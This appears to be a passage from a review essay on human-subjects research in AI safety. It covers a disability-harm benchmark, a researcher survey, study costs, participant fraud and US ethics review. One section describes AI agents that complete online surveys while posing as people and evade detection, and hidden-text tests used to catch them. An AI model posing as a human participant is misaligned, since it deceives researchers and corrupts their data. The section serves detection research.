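The evaluators disagreed about 27.2% of the replies. Their average kappa was 0.31, and for pity it was 0.09, barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues think this is because disabled people differ about what is harmful. That is plausible, because each evaluator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience. But with so little agreement, a single rate of harm for pity is not very informative, and developers would learn more from the share of evaluators who objected to each reply.

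Critics of participatory work use the term "participation-washing" for projects that consult people for appearance's sake without changing any decisions. This is similar to what Bo and colleagues call human-washing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that evaluators often exclude affected communities or include them only as a token, and that many consult them without sharing power.

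By that standard, *DisaBench* is better than most, because a veto gives people real power. However, the fifth person, whom the team chose for expertise in red teaming, had the final say on all 143 disputed replies. The workshop participants also came through a network for disabled employees, so people whom disability keeps out of work probably had little influence. Kim and colleagues kept no record of what each participant contributed, which protects privacy but prevents outsiders from checking how much the workshops shaped the list.

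Short sessions can be more than a token exercise. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four groups had 30 minutes to classify the harms an AI system might do to queer people and propose remedies. The researchers acknowledge that this limited the depth of the analysis, but half an hour may be enough for their aim, which was to collect harms that participants recognised from their own lives. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) involved participants for longer. Its researchers interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which respond to wrongdoing by repairing harm, then presented the findings to six of them and used their responses to design a way of evaluating language models.

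*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) warns that a community that helps design an evaluation may get no immediate or tangible benefit, such as better images of its members from the models people use. Researchers outside the AI companies can't promise such improvements, but they can pay participants, tell them at the start who will decide whether anything changes, and publish which of the participants' proposals they rejected and why. A developer that runs its own participatory study has less excuse for leaving participants without such improvements, since it can fix the model.

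## How researchers in different disciplines value studies of people

Researchers might neglect studies of people because they doubt their value or because something prevents them from doing them. Published papers can't show which, because studies that were never run leave no record. To find out, Bo and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers. Their results, published in August 2026, are the main direct evidence on the question.

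### Who answered

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which draws both safety and ethics researchers. According to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The team contacted attendees with some record of research, such as a published paper, and found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. They did not pay participants.

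Each person chose one main area of research.

| Group | Kind of work | Surveyed | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Building and testing models, alignment, interpretability | 32 | 6 |
| Sociotechnical | Psychology, human-computer interaction, social science | 26 | 5 |
| Governance | Policy, law, economics | 25 | 4 |
| Normative | Philosophy and ethics | 10 | 2 |

The groups overlap a good deal, because 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area. Bo and colleagues left the Normative group out of most statistical comparisons because it was small.

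About 71% of respondents worked or studied at universities. Only seven worked in industry, as did one of the 17 interviewees. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the people who decide how a company tests its models before release. The interviewees had also volunteered to talk about human-subjects research, and ten of them already had some experience with it or something similar.

### What researchers do and what they would like to do

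Respondents rated how often they used each kind of human-subjects research, then how far they would incorporate it in their work. Bo and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 4 and subtracted the first rating from the second to get the gap between them. Someone who scored 1 for doing field studies and 3 for wanting to do them would have a gap of 2.

Every group of researchers wanted to do more of every kind of study than it did. Sociotechnical researchers both did and wanted to do more human-subjects research than Technical and Governance researchers.

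The survey compared four pairs of approaches: quantitative and qualitative, laboratory and field, experimental and observational, and studies of representative samples and of particular communities. The only significant difference was that respondents as a whole preferred field studies to laboratory studies, which suggests that they care more about realistic conditions than about tight control. They showed no clear preference between quantitative and qualitative studies, although a survey of 93 people could miss a modest one.

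The gap is weaker evidence of unmet demand than it looks. Expressing an interest in fieldwork is easy, while doing it may take a year. The aspiration question also asked how relevant or useful each method would be, so a high rating could mean that respondents thought a method useful, not that they wanted to use it. More importantly, Bo and colleagues did not ask the same pair of questions about benchmarks or red teaming, so the gap may only reflect busy researchers wishing they did more of everything. Even so, the ratings make it unlikely that most of these respondents see no use in studying people.

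Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than Sociotechnical and Governance researchers did. Bo and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to stay within their own discipline. Part of the reason may be that a Technical researcher can often find everyone a project needs among other Technical researchers, while a lawyer who wants to test a model usually has to look outside their field.

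Some interviewees wanted to collaborate but did not know whom to approach. One Normative researcher found it hard to meet experts in human-centred AI. A Sociotechnical researcher thought social scientists should approach the safety community rather than wait for an invitation. Even the conference did not fully solve this problem; a Governance researcher said the safety groups had the money and the presence there.

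### Four scenarios

Bo and colleagues also tested whether researchers prefer methods that involve people when they think about the field as a whole. Respondents read about four risks:

- biased AI decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring (high risk, current);
- human extinction caused by misaligned AI (high risk, future);
- programmers losing their skills (low risk, current);
- the decline of less common languages (low risk, future).

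They rated the usefulness of four methods for each risk. For the loss of programming skills, these included a benchmark of whether an AI's replies leave decisions to the user, and repeated programming tests of company employees. The outcome measure was the rating of methods that study people minus the rating of the other methods, so a positive number means they preferred studying people.

The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for some individuals to favour human methods more than others do. If the factors simply add up, and the starting point is a Sociotechnical researcher considering a high-risk, current harm, the model is

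preference = 0.74 − 0.38L − 0.33F − 0.32T − 0.24G

L is 1 for a low-risk harm, F for a future harm, T for a Technical researcher and G for a Governance researcher, and each is otherwise 0. For a Technical researcher considering human extinction, the prediction is 0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32, or 0.09.

| Scenario | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
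| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Loss of skills (low risk, current) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Decline of languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The model predicts that Technical researchers prefer human methods for biased decisions, rate human and other methods about equally for extinction and loss of skills, and prefer other methods only for the decline of languages. The timing of a harm matters about as much as the researcher's discipline. The preference for human methods is 0.33 lower for future harms than for current ones, and 0.32 lower among Technical researchers than among Sociotechnical ones.

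These are predictions from a model that, as reported, applies the same difference between disciplines to every scenario. Technical researchers' actual ratings could differ from the table, for example if they doubted human methods mainly for the extinction scenario. The Governance figures are less certain because that group's difference from the Sociotechnical group was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

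Bo and colleagues conclude that Technical researchers undervalue human methods. Their survey shows that Technical researchers value these methods less than Sociotechnical researchers do, but it can't show which group is right. The results are equally consistent with Sociotechnical researchers overvaluing the methods they were trained in. Bo and colleagues disclose that they have all done human-subjects research, which may have made their interpretation seem more natural.

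The groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were, so disagreement about which harms matter is unlikely to explain their different preferences.

### Problems with the scenario test

The human and non-human methods differed in more than whether they involved people. For biased decisions, one non-human option was to try to prevent the harm by building mathematical fairness constraints into training, while one human option was to measure it by analysing a large dataset of how AI-assisted decisions had affected individuals. A respondent might prefer the dataset analysis because it uses real outcomes, whether or not anyone collects new data from people.

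Some of the options that appear to involve human subjects would not usually count as human-subjects research. Analysing that dataset might need no new participants. For extinction risk, one option was to have expert red teamers try out strategies against misalignment, which makes them part of the test rather than its subjects. A Technical researcher could rate red teaming highly and still see no point in interviews or experiments.

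The study also used only one scenario for each combination of risk and timing. If the human methods offered for extinction and languages happened to be poor, this would appear in the statistical model as a general preference for other methods when harms lie in the future. That may well have happened with extinction. Interviews with teams that have deployed powerful systems can reveal early warning signs, but only so much about a system that nobody has built yet. Researchers who preferred to inspect the AI model may have made a sensible judgement about that particular problem.

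### Is the true divide larger?

People who dislike human-subjects research were probably less likely to answer a survey about it. Bo and colleagues infer from this that the real effects are stronger than the ones they measured, but this does not follow for the average gap between aspiration and practice. Researchers who see no use in studying people would report little of either, so their gap would be close to zero, and including more of them would make the average smaller.

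The true difference between Sociotechnical and Technical researchers could be larger or smaller than it appears. If the survey attracted enthusiasts who raised the average preference in both groups by 0.2 points, the difference would still be 0.32. If they raised the Technical average by 0.3 and the Sociotechnical average by 0.1, the true difference would be 0.52. With those two numbers reversed, it would be 0.12.

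The paper's guess is still plausible, because a Technical researcher who attends a conference with lawyers and philosophers and then volunteers for a survey on human-subjects research is probably more open to it than most Technical researchers. But the survey may also have appealed most to committed Sociotechnical researchers. A random sample of authors from the main machine-learning conferences, with a record of who declined, would help show whether the guess is right.

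### Why some researchers prefer other methods

The survey also asked respondents to rate, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (a high impact), how much various obstacles had affected their ability to do human-subjects research. The five obstacles that concern methods and preferences all scored lower on average than lack of time or money.

| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
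| Uncertainty about how to do such studies | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Preference to leave such studies to other disciplines | 1.4 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| Poor fit with the research goal | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Only the first two differed significantly between groups. Technical and Sociotechnical researchers gave the same low score to doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful, but Technical researchers were much less sure how to conduct them. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to hold Technical researchers back more than scepticism does. However, respondents could skip questions that did not apply to them, so the averages may leave out anyone who had never considered studying people.

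The sharpest criticism of existing human studies came from outside the Technical group. A Governance researcher called trials of human–AI interaction badly designed and poorly controlled. A Sociotechnical researcher said that some studies use methods that can't answer their research questions, and a Normative researcher objected to how studies measure trust in AI. These critics mostly wanted to improve human studies, not reduce their number. A Technical researcher in industry said that developers update models too often to test every version on people. Another interviewee suggested simulation as a more practical way to study effects on large populations, but the simulated users that researchers have checked so far often behave differently from real ones.

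Training could help technical researchers who know little about qualitative methods. One such interviewee already accepted that qualitative evidence matters. In their own work, they had assumed that somebody else had already defined a bad output, and they described arriving at that definition as "the really hard part".

Machine-learning researchers are used to comparing systems by a single score, so some interviewees found uplift trials, which produce one, more appealing than other human studies. The strongest complaint about this habit came from the technical researcher in industry, who said that people arbitrarily choose a scale from 0 to 100 and then agree to treat it as the measure of what is good.

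Some researchers disliked the messiness of data from people. Others thought their colleagues would respect them less for collecting it. One woman in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Another interviewee suggested that safety researchers might find human-computer interaction more attractive if its practitioners described their work differently.

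These reasons call for different responses. Critics who question a study's validity may be right, in which case the solution is to design a better study. A method's prestige does not affect whether it works, but it may influence what a junior researcher chooses to do.

### Human-washing

If researchers neglect studies of people, conferences could require participants in every paper on interaction harms, or regulators could require developers to conduct a user study before release. Bo and colleagues warn that such requirements could lead to human-washing, in which researchers include participants for appearance's sake without the rigour needed to make the results informative.

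Something similar has happened in city planning. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, describe how cities began to require participation workshops before approving a project. These workshops can become a performance in which experts listen to residents and then ignore their requests, so the developer meets the requirement without changing the building's design.

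Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search did not include the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a smaller review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five had tested their methods with users.

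Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to evaluate systems meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Many were also almost certain to favour the new method, because they asked little more than whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one full of grammatical mistakes.

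These researchers apparently ran weak studies without any general rule that made them do so. A rule could produce more weak studies, since somebody who sees no value in a study has an incentive to run the cheapest one that qualifies. If a regulator required only that developers test a companion chatbot "with human participants", a developer could recruit 20 people per group. By the standard sample-size formula, such a study would reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the size researchers usually call small. The developer could then truthfully announce that a trial had found no significant harm. Such a study may be worse than none, because it reassures people without good reason.

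The danger is a reason to write requirements carefully rather than to have none. A regulator could specify the smallest effect a study must be able to detect and the users its participants should resemble, and could require the developer to register the outcome measure in advance. Bo and colleagues add that researchers need training and support before such studies become compulsory.

### The divide in published papers

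Two studies of the research literature also describe a divided field, but they compare AI safety with AI ethics, while Bo and colleagues compare disciplines that each include people from both communities. For example, someone who designs mathematical measures of fairness works in AI ethics but might well belong to the Technical group. So although the two kinds of evidence are related, neither can confirm the other.

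Roytburg and Miller, who found in a network analysis that most collaborations stay within one community, also measured how easily researchers could reach one another through co-authors. Within five steps along a chain of co-authors, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were connected. The figure would have been 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been distributed at random, so the communities are somewhat further apart than chance would predict. Among authors with at least two papers, 51.0% had used keywords from both fields, so the separation is mainly between specialists.

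This analysis provides no direct evidence about attitudes to human-subjects research, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by topic. A fairness paper with 5,000 participants and one with none would both count as ethics papers.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that participatory methods appeared in the ethics papers but were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. This fits the survey's finding that Technical researchers do less research with people. But participatory work is only one kind of human-subjects research, so the comparison would not count large persuasion trials run by safety researchers. The classification also relied on titles and abstracts, which may not mention a small study with participants.

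They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. These were largely narrow technical or empirical papers that had little reason to discuss it. A paper on a new way to detect outliers, for example, doesn't need to take a position on AI ethics. The label therefore fits these papers poorly, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field, and 59 tried to combine the concerns of both.

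A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers checked its work by scoring 272 papers themselves. At first, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's on how much a paper engaged with the other field (kappa 0.48) and less on how far it combined the two (0.38). They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the increase partly reflects the model's influence on the researchers, so the final figures make the check look stronger than it was.

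The ethics and safety fields rarely engage with each other, but they share some concerns about evaluation. Of the few papers that engaged with the other field, about three-quarters from each side discussed what evidence a claim about safety needs. Ethics papers questioned whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, and safety papers raised the same doubt about tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Several Technical researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues also criticised benchmarks for poor construct validity.

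The texts of safety and ethics papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category, although safety researchers who study people would most likely place themselves there.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension between the fields comes more from the different disciplines they draw on than from conflicting values. The survey partly supports this idea, since respondents largely agreed on how serious the risks were and differed more in which methods they knew how to use.

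## Time, money, participants and supervision

Researchers who value studies of people and know how to run them may still lack the time, money, participants or supervision. Respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey rated the impact of practical obstacles on the same scale as their doubts about methods, with 4 meaning high impact. The table gives the average ratings for all disciplines and includes one of those doubts for comparison.

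| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to do such studies | 1.6 |
| Difficulty with ethics compliance | 1.0 |
| Concern about acceptance by usual publications | 1.0 |
| Concern about career | 0.93 |

The ratings for time, funding and participants did not differ significantly between disciplines. Scarce resources may therefore explain why every group does fewer human studies than it would like, but probably not why Technical researchers do fewer than Sociotechnical ones. However, researchers who rarely do such studies may underrate the obstacles, since they may never have tried to recruit 500 people.

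"Lack of time" can also mean different things, including that a researcher has time for research but a study with human subjects takes more of it than benchmarks do. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large human-subjects study and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months.

### Supervisors and careers

Concern about career has the lowest average rating in the table, 0.93, but it could still affect a minority badly. The average would be about the same if nearly everyone chose 1 or if about 23% chose 4 and everyone else chose 0.

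The interviews suggest that a few people are badly affected. One student's mentors opposed work with human subjects. Two others said that their institutions or leaders did not see the value of empirical methods. A doctoral student had an adviser who cared mainly about improving benchmark scores and building artificial general intelligence. The student had failed to change the adviser's mind, and planned to include the work that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

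The woman who avoided human studies for fear of her colleagues' reaction wanted them to accept her as a theorist. She also struggled to meet the publication norms of both theoretical AI and human-computer interaction, which are hard to reconcile.

The survey may have missed some of these problems because its question was about a lack of collaborators or advisers. A student whose adviser forbids human studies still has an adviser, and could honestly answer 0. Seventeen volunteers cannot show how common such cases are, but opposition from a supervisor is hard to get around because junior researchers depend on the people near them for contacts and credibility. Some interviewees had resorted to writing to strangers or joining student groups.

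### What a study costs

One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Bo and colleagues use this contrast to argue that funders should allow for the higher cost of human research. Human research probably does cost more, but they compare a typical computational paper with an expensive human study, and the lower figure presumably leaves out salaries.

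Some human studies are very cheap. The basic cost is

payments = number of people × hours each × hourly pay

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and paid them $1.25 for a five-minute survey or $2.50 for a ten-minute one, a total of $375 before platform fees. Bean and colleagues paid each of the 1,298 people in their medical-advice trial £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. They also paid 98 people whom they replaced because the chatbot failed to respond, which would add roughly £220 at the same rate.

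Payments to participants were probably a small part of that trial's full cost. Seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience helped write the scenarios and set the correct answers, and the team ran three pilot studies. If each doctor spent ten hours on the work and their time was worth £100 an hour, their contribution alone would be worth £7,000, more than twice the payments to participants.

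Costs rise quickly when a study needs to detect small or rare effects, or to follow people for longer. The next table uses the sample sizes calculated earlier for two-group experiments. It assumes pay of $12 an hour, about what *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, paid people on Prolific. In the month-long trials, participants must use a chatbot for five minutes a day for 28 days.

| Study | People | Payments |
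|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute survey, effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 786 | About $1,600 |
| Month-long trial, effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 786 | About $22,000 |
| Month-long trial, effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 3,140 | About $88,000 |
| Month-long trial, harm affecting 0.2% instead of 0.1% | 47,000 | About $1.3 million |

These figures leave out staff, platform fees and people who drop out. Even so, costs vary too much between studies to call human-subjects research expensive in general. Many laboratories could afford a short experiment on flattery, while a trial large enough to detect a rare mental health crisis would need a major funder.

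Demanding tasks also raise costs. The 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' biology trial worked four hours a day for eight weeks. If they all came five days a week, that would be about 24,500 hours, which at $12 an hour would cost about $294,000, excluding laboratory equipment. Specialists cost even more. METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in its first trial, more than 12 times the rate in the table.

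### Time and the pace of model releases

A larger budget can pay for research assistants, but it can't shorten a trial that has to run for a month. Getting from data to publication may take longer than recruiting and testing people. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, ending in October 2024, but the paper did not appear until February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested.

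A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that fieldwork depends on building partnerships and might take ten times as long as laboratory work, for a smaller study. One delay can also cause others, because a team waiting for a grant can't start recruiting, and slow recruitment holds up its other work. Paskov and colleagues say that rigorous uplift studies of long tasks may take months or years, during which both the AI system and the question worth asking can change.

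Peer review can make this worse. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers may ask why a team did not try another model, which would mean recruiting a new group of participants.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying a behaviour that many models share instead of a particular product. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, varied how warm a chatbot was, so their results may still be informative about later chatbots that are similarly warm. This approach doesn't help when a regulator wants to know whether one new model is safe to release next month.

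### Finding the right people

Ordinary adults are easy to recruit online, but many questions about AI safety concern more specific groups. *Generative Gap Filling* got about 500 responses through Prolific but only 48 from lawyers and judges, whom the researchers reached through alumni contacts. One team in Paskov and colleagues' study recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Three of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had trouble reaching medical specialists or patients.

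Substitute participants may be good enough for some purposes. Law students could show whether a chatbot's explanation of a statute is confusing, but they are less suitable for testing whether a lawyer with 20 years' experience would notice an invented case. A Technical interviewee thought studies of students and online workers were less relevant and less valid. This worry is reasonable when expertise affects the result, but much weaker when the product is meant for the general public.

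Specific requirements can also attract fraud. One interviewee had to recruit several times after scammers answered a call for people with unusual qualifications. *Attack of the bots* describes an extreme example, an online survey of men who have sex with men that received 13 responses in about six months. After somebody posted the link on social media in February 2023, the survey received more than 500 responses in an hour and over 2,000 in a day, many of them illogical or identical.

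Fraudulent participants are hardest to detect in studies of hard-to-reach groups. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists, among its warning signs, an unusual number of people who claim to belong to a highly underrepresented group, and people who refuse to give professional details. But a researcher who advertises for people with chatbot-related delusions wants many replies from a rare group, and genuine participants may have good reasons to hide who they are. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, which describes a survey of people with long COVID, recommends planning several kinds of checks in advance and adapting them to the population.

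### Answers written by AI

AI has created two further problems for online research. An AI agent can complete a whole survey while posing as a person, and a real participant can ask a chatbot for help with some answers. The first became a prominent concern after *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presented an agent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection.

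Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how often such agents actually answer online surveys, using tests that people rarely fail. Some checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or asked questions that AI can answer but most people can't. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

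Some of those failures are false alarms. A rough correction is

share of AI agents = (failure rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the tests catch every agent, the estimated share of agents is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%, for Prolific and 39.5% for Mechanical Turk. The true shares may be lower, because people at home can fail by pasting in text they looked up, which the supervised group had less chance to do. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the supervised group's. The true shares could also be higher if the tests missed some agents, as they did in a third of the surveys that one commercial agent completed with a person's help.

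People who use a chatbot for part of a survey are a separate group. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records on the platform. The workers had used AI for 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. Yet 68.4% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

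This difference between people and submissions helps explain why published estimates vary so much. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major platform admitted using AI for open-ended questions. The rate in any one study could still be low if most of them do so only occasionally. Estimates also vary by platform. Xu and Malkin, who looked for signs such as pasted text, estimated that under 10% of participants used AI on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

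Sehgal and colleagues' 1% is the best estimate for Prolific because it comes from records of what people did. It could be too low because it covers only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. People who cheat often may also have been less willing to hand over their records, though those who refused used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. However, all the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate.

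Researchers still disagree somewhat about how alarmed to be by the risk of AI-produced data in online studies. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected that AI had produced some of the data in a reaction-time experiment with 39 people on Prolific, because the response times resembled simulated ones. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. One member of the Rothschild team works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Sehgal and colleagues, who report no competing interests, reached a similar conclusion from much better data.

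### How much contamination matters

Suppose a share c of the answers comes from AI and does not respond to what the experiment varies. The measured effect then shrinks:

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

With 10% contamination, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations would appear as 0.36, which matches a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite. To keep the same chance of detecting the effect, a study would need 1 / (1 − c)² times as many people, where c is the contamination rate. That is 2% more people at the 1% rate on Prolific, 23% more at 10%, and nearly three times as many at 40%. A platform that charges less per participant can therefore cost more overall if its contamination rate is high.

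AI-written answers can also distort a result in one direction. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. People on Mechanical Turk at first seemed much more tolerant of AI use than the supervised group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspicious answers.

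Removing such answers is a particular problem for research on AI reliance. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life were more likely to use it on a study. Excluding everyone who used AI would therefore remove some of the heaviest users, who may be the people most important to the study. It seems better to record AI use and report the results with and without the participants who used it.

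### Countermeasures

Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, which reduced participants' AI use but made the data worse. On Prolific, they asked people not to use AI and detected no use. But AI use there was already so low that a group of 50 was too small to show how much the request helped. Software that detects AI writing is also of limited use, because it was designed for long texts and survey answers are short.

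Researchers rarely penalize participants financially for using AI. In the 60 submissions where Sehgal and colleagues could see that the instructions banned AI and a payment decision had been made, researchers paid every worker who had used it. Refusing to pay suspected AI users would also penalize honest participants, about 24 of every 1,000 at a false alarm rate of 2.4%. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use.

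Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers by their record across many studies as well as by single answers. Five percent of the workers made 64.1% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them would have lowered the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. These workers were identified after the fact, so a platform that had to predict who they were would achieve a smaller reduction.

No test will stay reliable indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and they never caught it. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, while people took 8.2. It also cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1, so fraud of that quality loses money for now. Faster, cheaper agents could change this, and Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping online data valid may make it more expensive to collect.

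Mechanical Turk, which had the worst results in both comparisons, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Its closure removes a source of bad data, but researchers can no longer repeat older Mechanical Turk experiments with participants from the same source.

### What funders and employers reward

Bo and colleagues argue that funders discourage human studies when they describe their grants in technical terms. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, two past examples that focused on alignment. A researcher who wants to interview chatbot users might not apply after reading such a description.

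Two examples are weak evidence about funding as a whole, especially since an alignment programme would probably favour technical work. It would be more informative to count how many proposals included human participants and how many of those were funded. There are also signs of support, as one interviewee who reviews grant applications saw promising movement towards sociotechnical research and two others said their laboratories had enough money for it.

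Prestige may matter as much as grants. Bo and colleagues point to research showing that industry papers tend to be cited more often than academic ones. They add that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused until very recently on what models can do rather than how people use them. A young researcher who modeled their work on the most cited papers would therefore have found few human studies to follow. The experiments and chat-log studies that these companies have since published could gradually change that.

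### Proposed remedies

Researchers have tested remedies for bad data much more than remedies for the lack of money or supervision.

| Obstacle | Proposed remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Pilot studies with simulated participants | One favourable comparison with human pilots |
| Funding | Grants that allow for the cost of human studies | None reported |
| Scarce participants | Studying staggered product roll-outs | None reported for uplift studies |
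| Dishonest participants | Vetting workers across studies | Better data in earlier research on Mechanical Turk |
| AI agents | Several detection tests at once | Checked on people and on AI agents |
| Unsupportive advisers | Joint supervision, visiting posts, funded rotations | None reported |
| Lack of training | Fellowships that include human research | None reported |

Bo and colleagues propose the remedies for funding, supervision and training. None of them deals directly with lack of time, the obstacle respondents rated highest, although a larger grant could pay for somebody to handle recruitment. Joint supervision makes sense when a student's adviser knows nothing about human studies. It may help less when the adviser opposes such studies, because the adviser would probably have to agree to it.

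Research teams could share a pool of participants, on the same principle as the shared task libraries that Paskov and colleagues describe. Prolific already provides a pool of ordinary adults, so a new one would be most useful for recruiting doctors, lawyers or people who talk to a companion chatbot every day. Its managers could verify each member's identity once so that every team didn't have to. They would also have to limit how often people took part, since someone who has been in ten studies of AI reliance may start to guess what the researchers are looking for.

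The effect of fellowships would be fairly easy to test. One interviewee's non-profit already pays for academic student fellowships, partly because universities can provide ethical oversight. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery, then compare how many studies with human participants the winners and losers of the lottery had completed three years later.

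## Ethics review, consent and access to company data

Researchers who have the time, money and participants for a human study usually still need an ethics committee's approval. Respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey gave difficulty with ethics compliance a low average rating, but it was one of three obstacles, out of 12, that the disciplines rated significantly differently. Technical researchers rated it 1.6 out of 4, Governance researchers 0.95 and Sociotechnical researchers 0.67.

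Technical researchers may find review hard because they have had less practice. Psychologists learn to write consent forms as students, while a machine-learning engineer may not see one until years into a career. Technical researchers' applications may also be harder, for example because a study of a manipulative chatbot raises more objections than a questionnaire study, or because their employer has no committee. The survey can't separate these explanations because it recorded only how much the obstacle had affected each person. Training would help researchers who lack practice, but it wouldn't solve the lack of a committee.

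### How review works in the United States

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and which federal agencies substantially revised in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes its text. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), deciding what review a project needs comes down to four questions:

1. Is it research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge"?
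2. Does it have human subjects? These are living people about whom a researcher obtains information by dealing with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.
3. Does it fall into an exempt category?
4. If not, does it pose more than minimal risk? Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination.

A benchmark has no human subjects, so its designers can stop at question 2. Annotators are harder to classify, because they provide information about a model's replies more than about themselves. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics treats them as distinct from human subjects, but argues for giving them the same protection. Chat logs can fall outside the rule even when the aim is to study users. According to the Congressional Research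 Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule does not cover private information if the researcher can't readily tell whose it is.

| Route | Which studies | Who decides | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Most surveys and interviews of adults; brief, harmless tasks that adults have agreed to do | No full committee, though some studies need a limited privacy check | Anonymous survey of programmers |
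| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies of types on an official list | One or more experienced reviewers, who can approve a study but not reject it | A month of chatting with an ordinary chatbot |
| Full | Other studies | A majority of the committee members at a meeting | A month with a chatbot designed to make people attached |

The committee, or IRB, needs at least five members, including somebody from outside science and somebody with no other tie to the institution.

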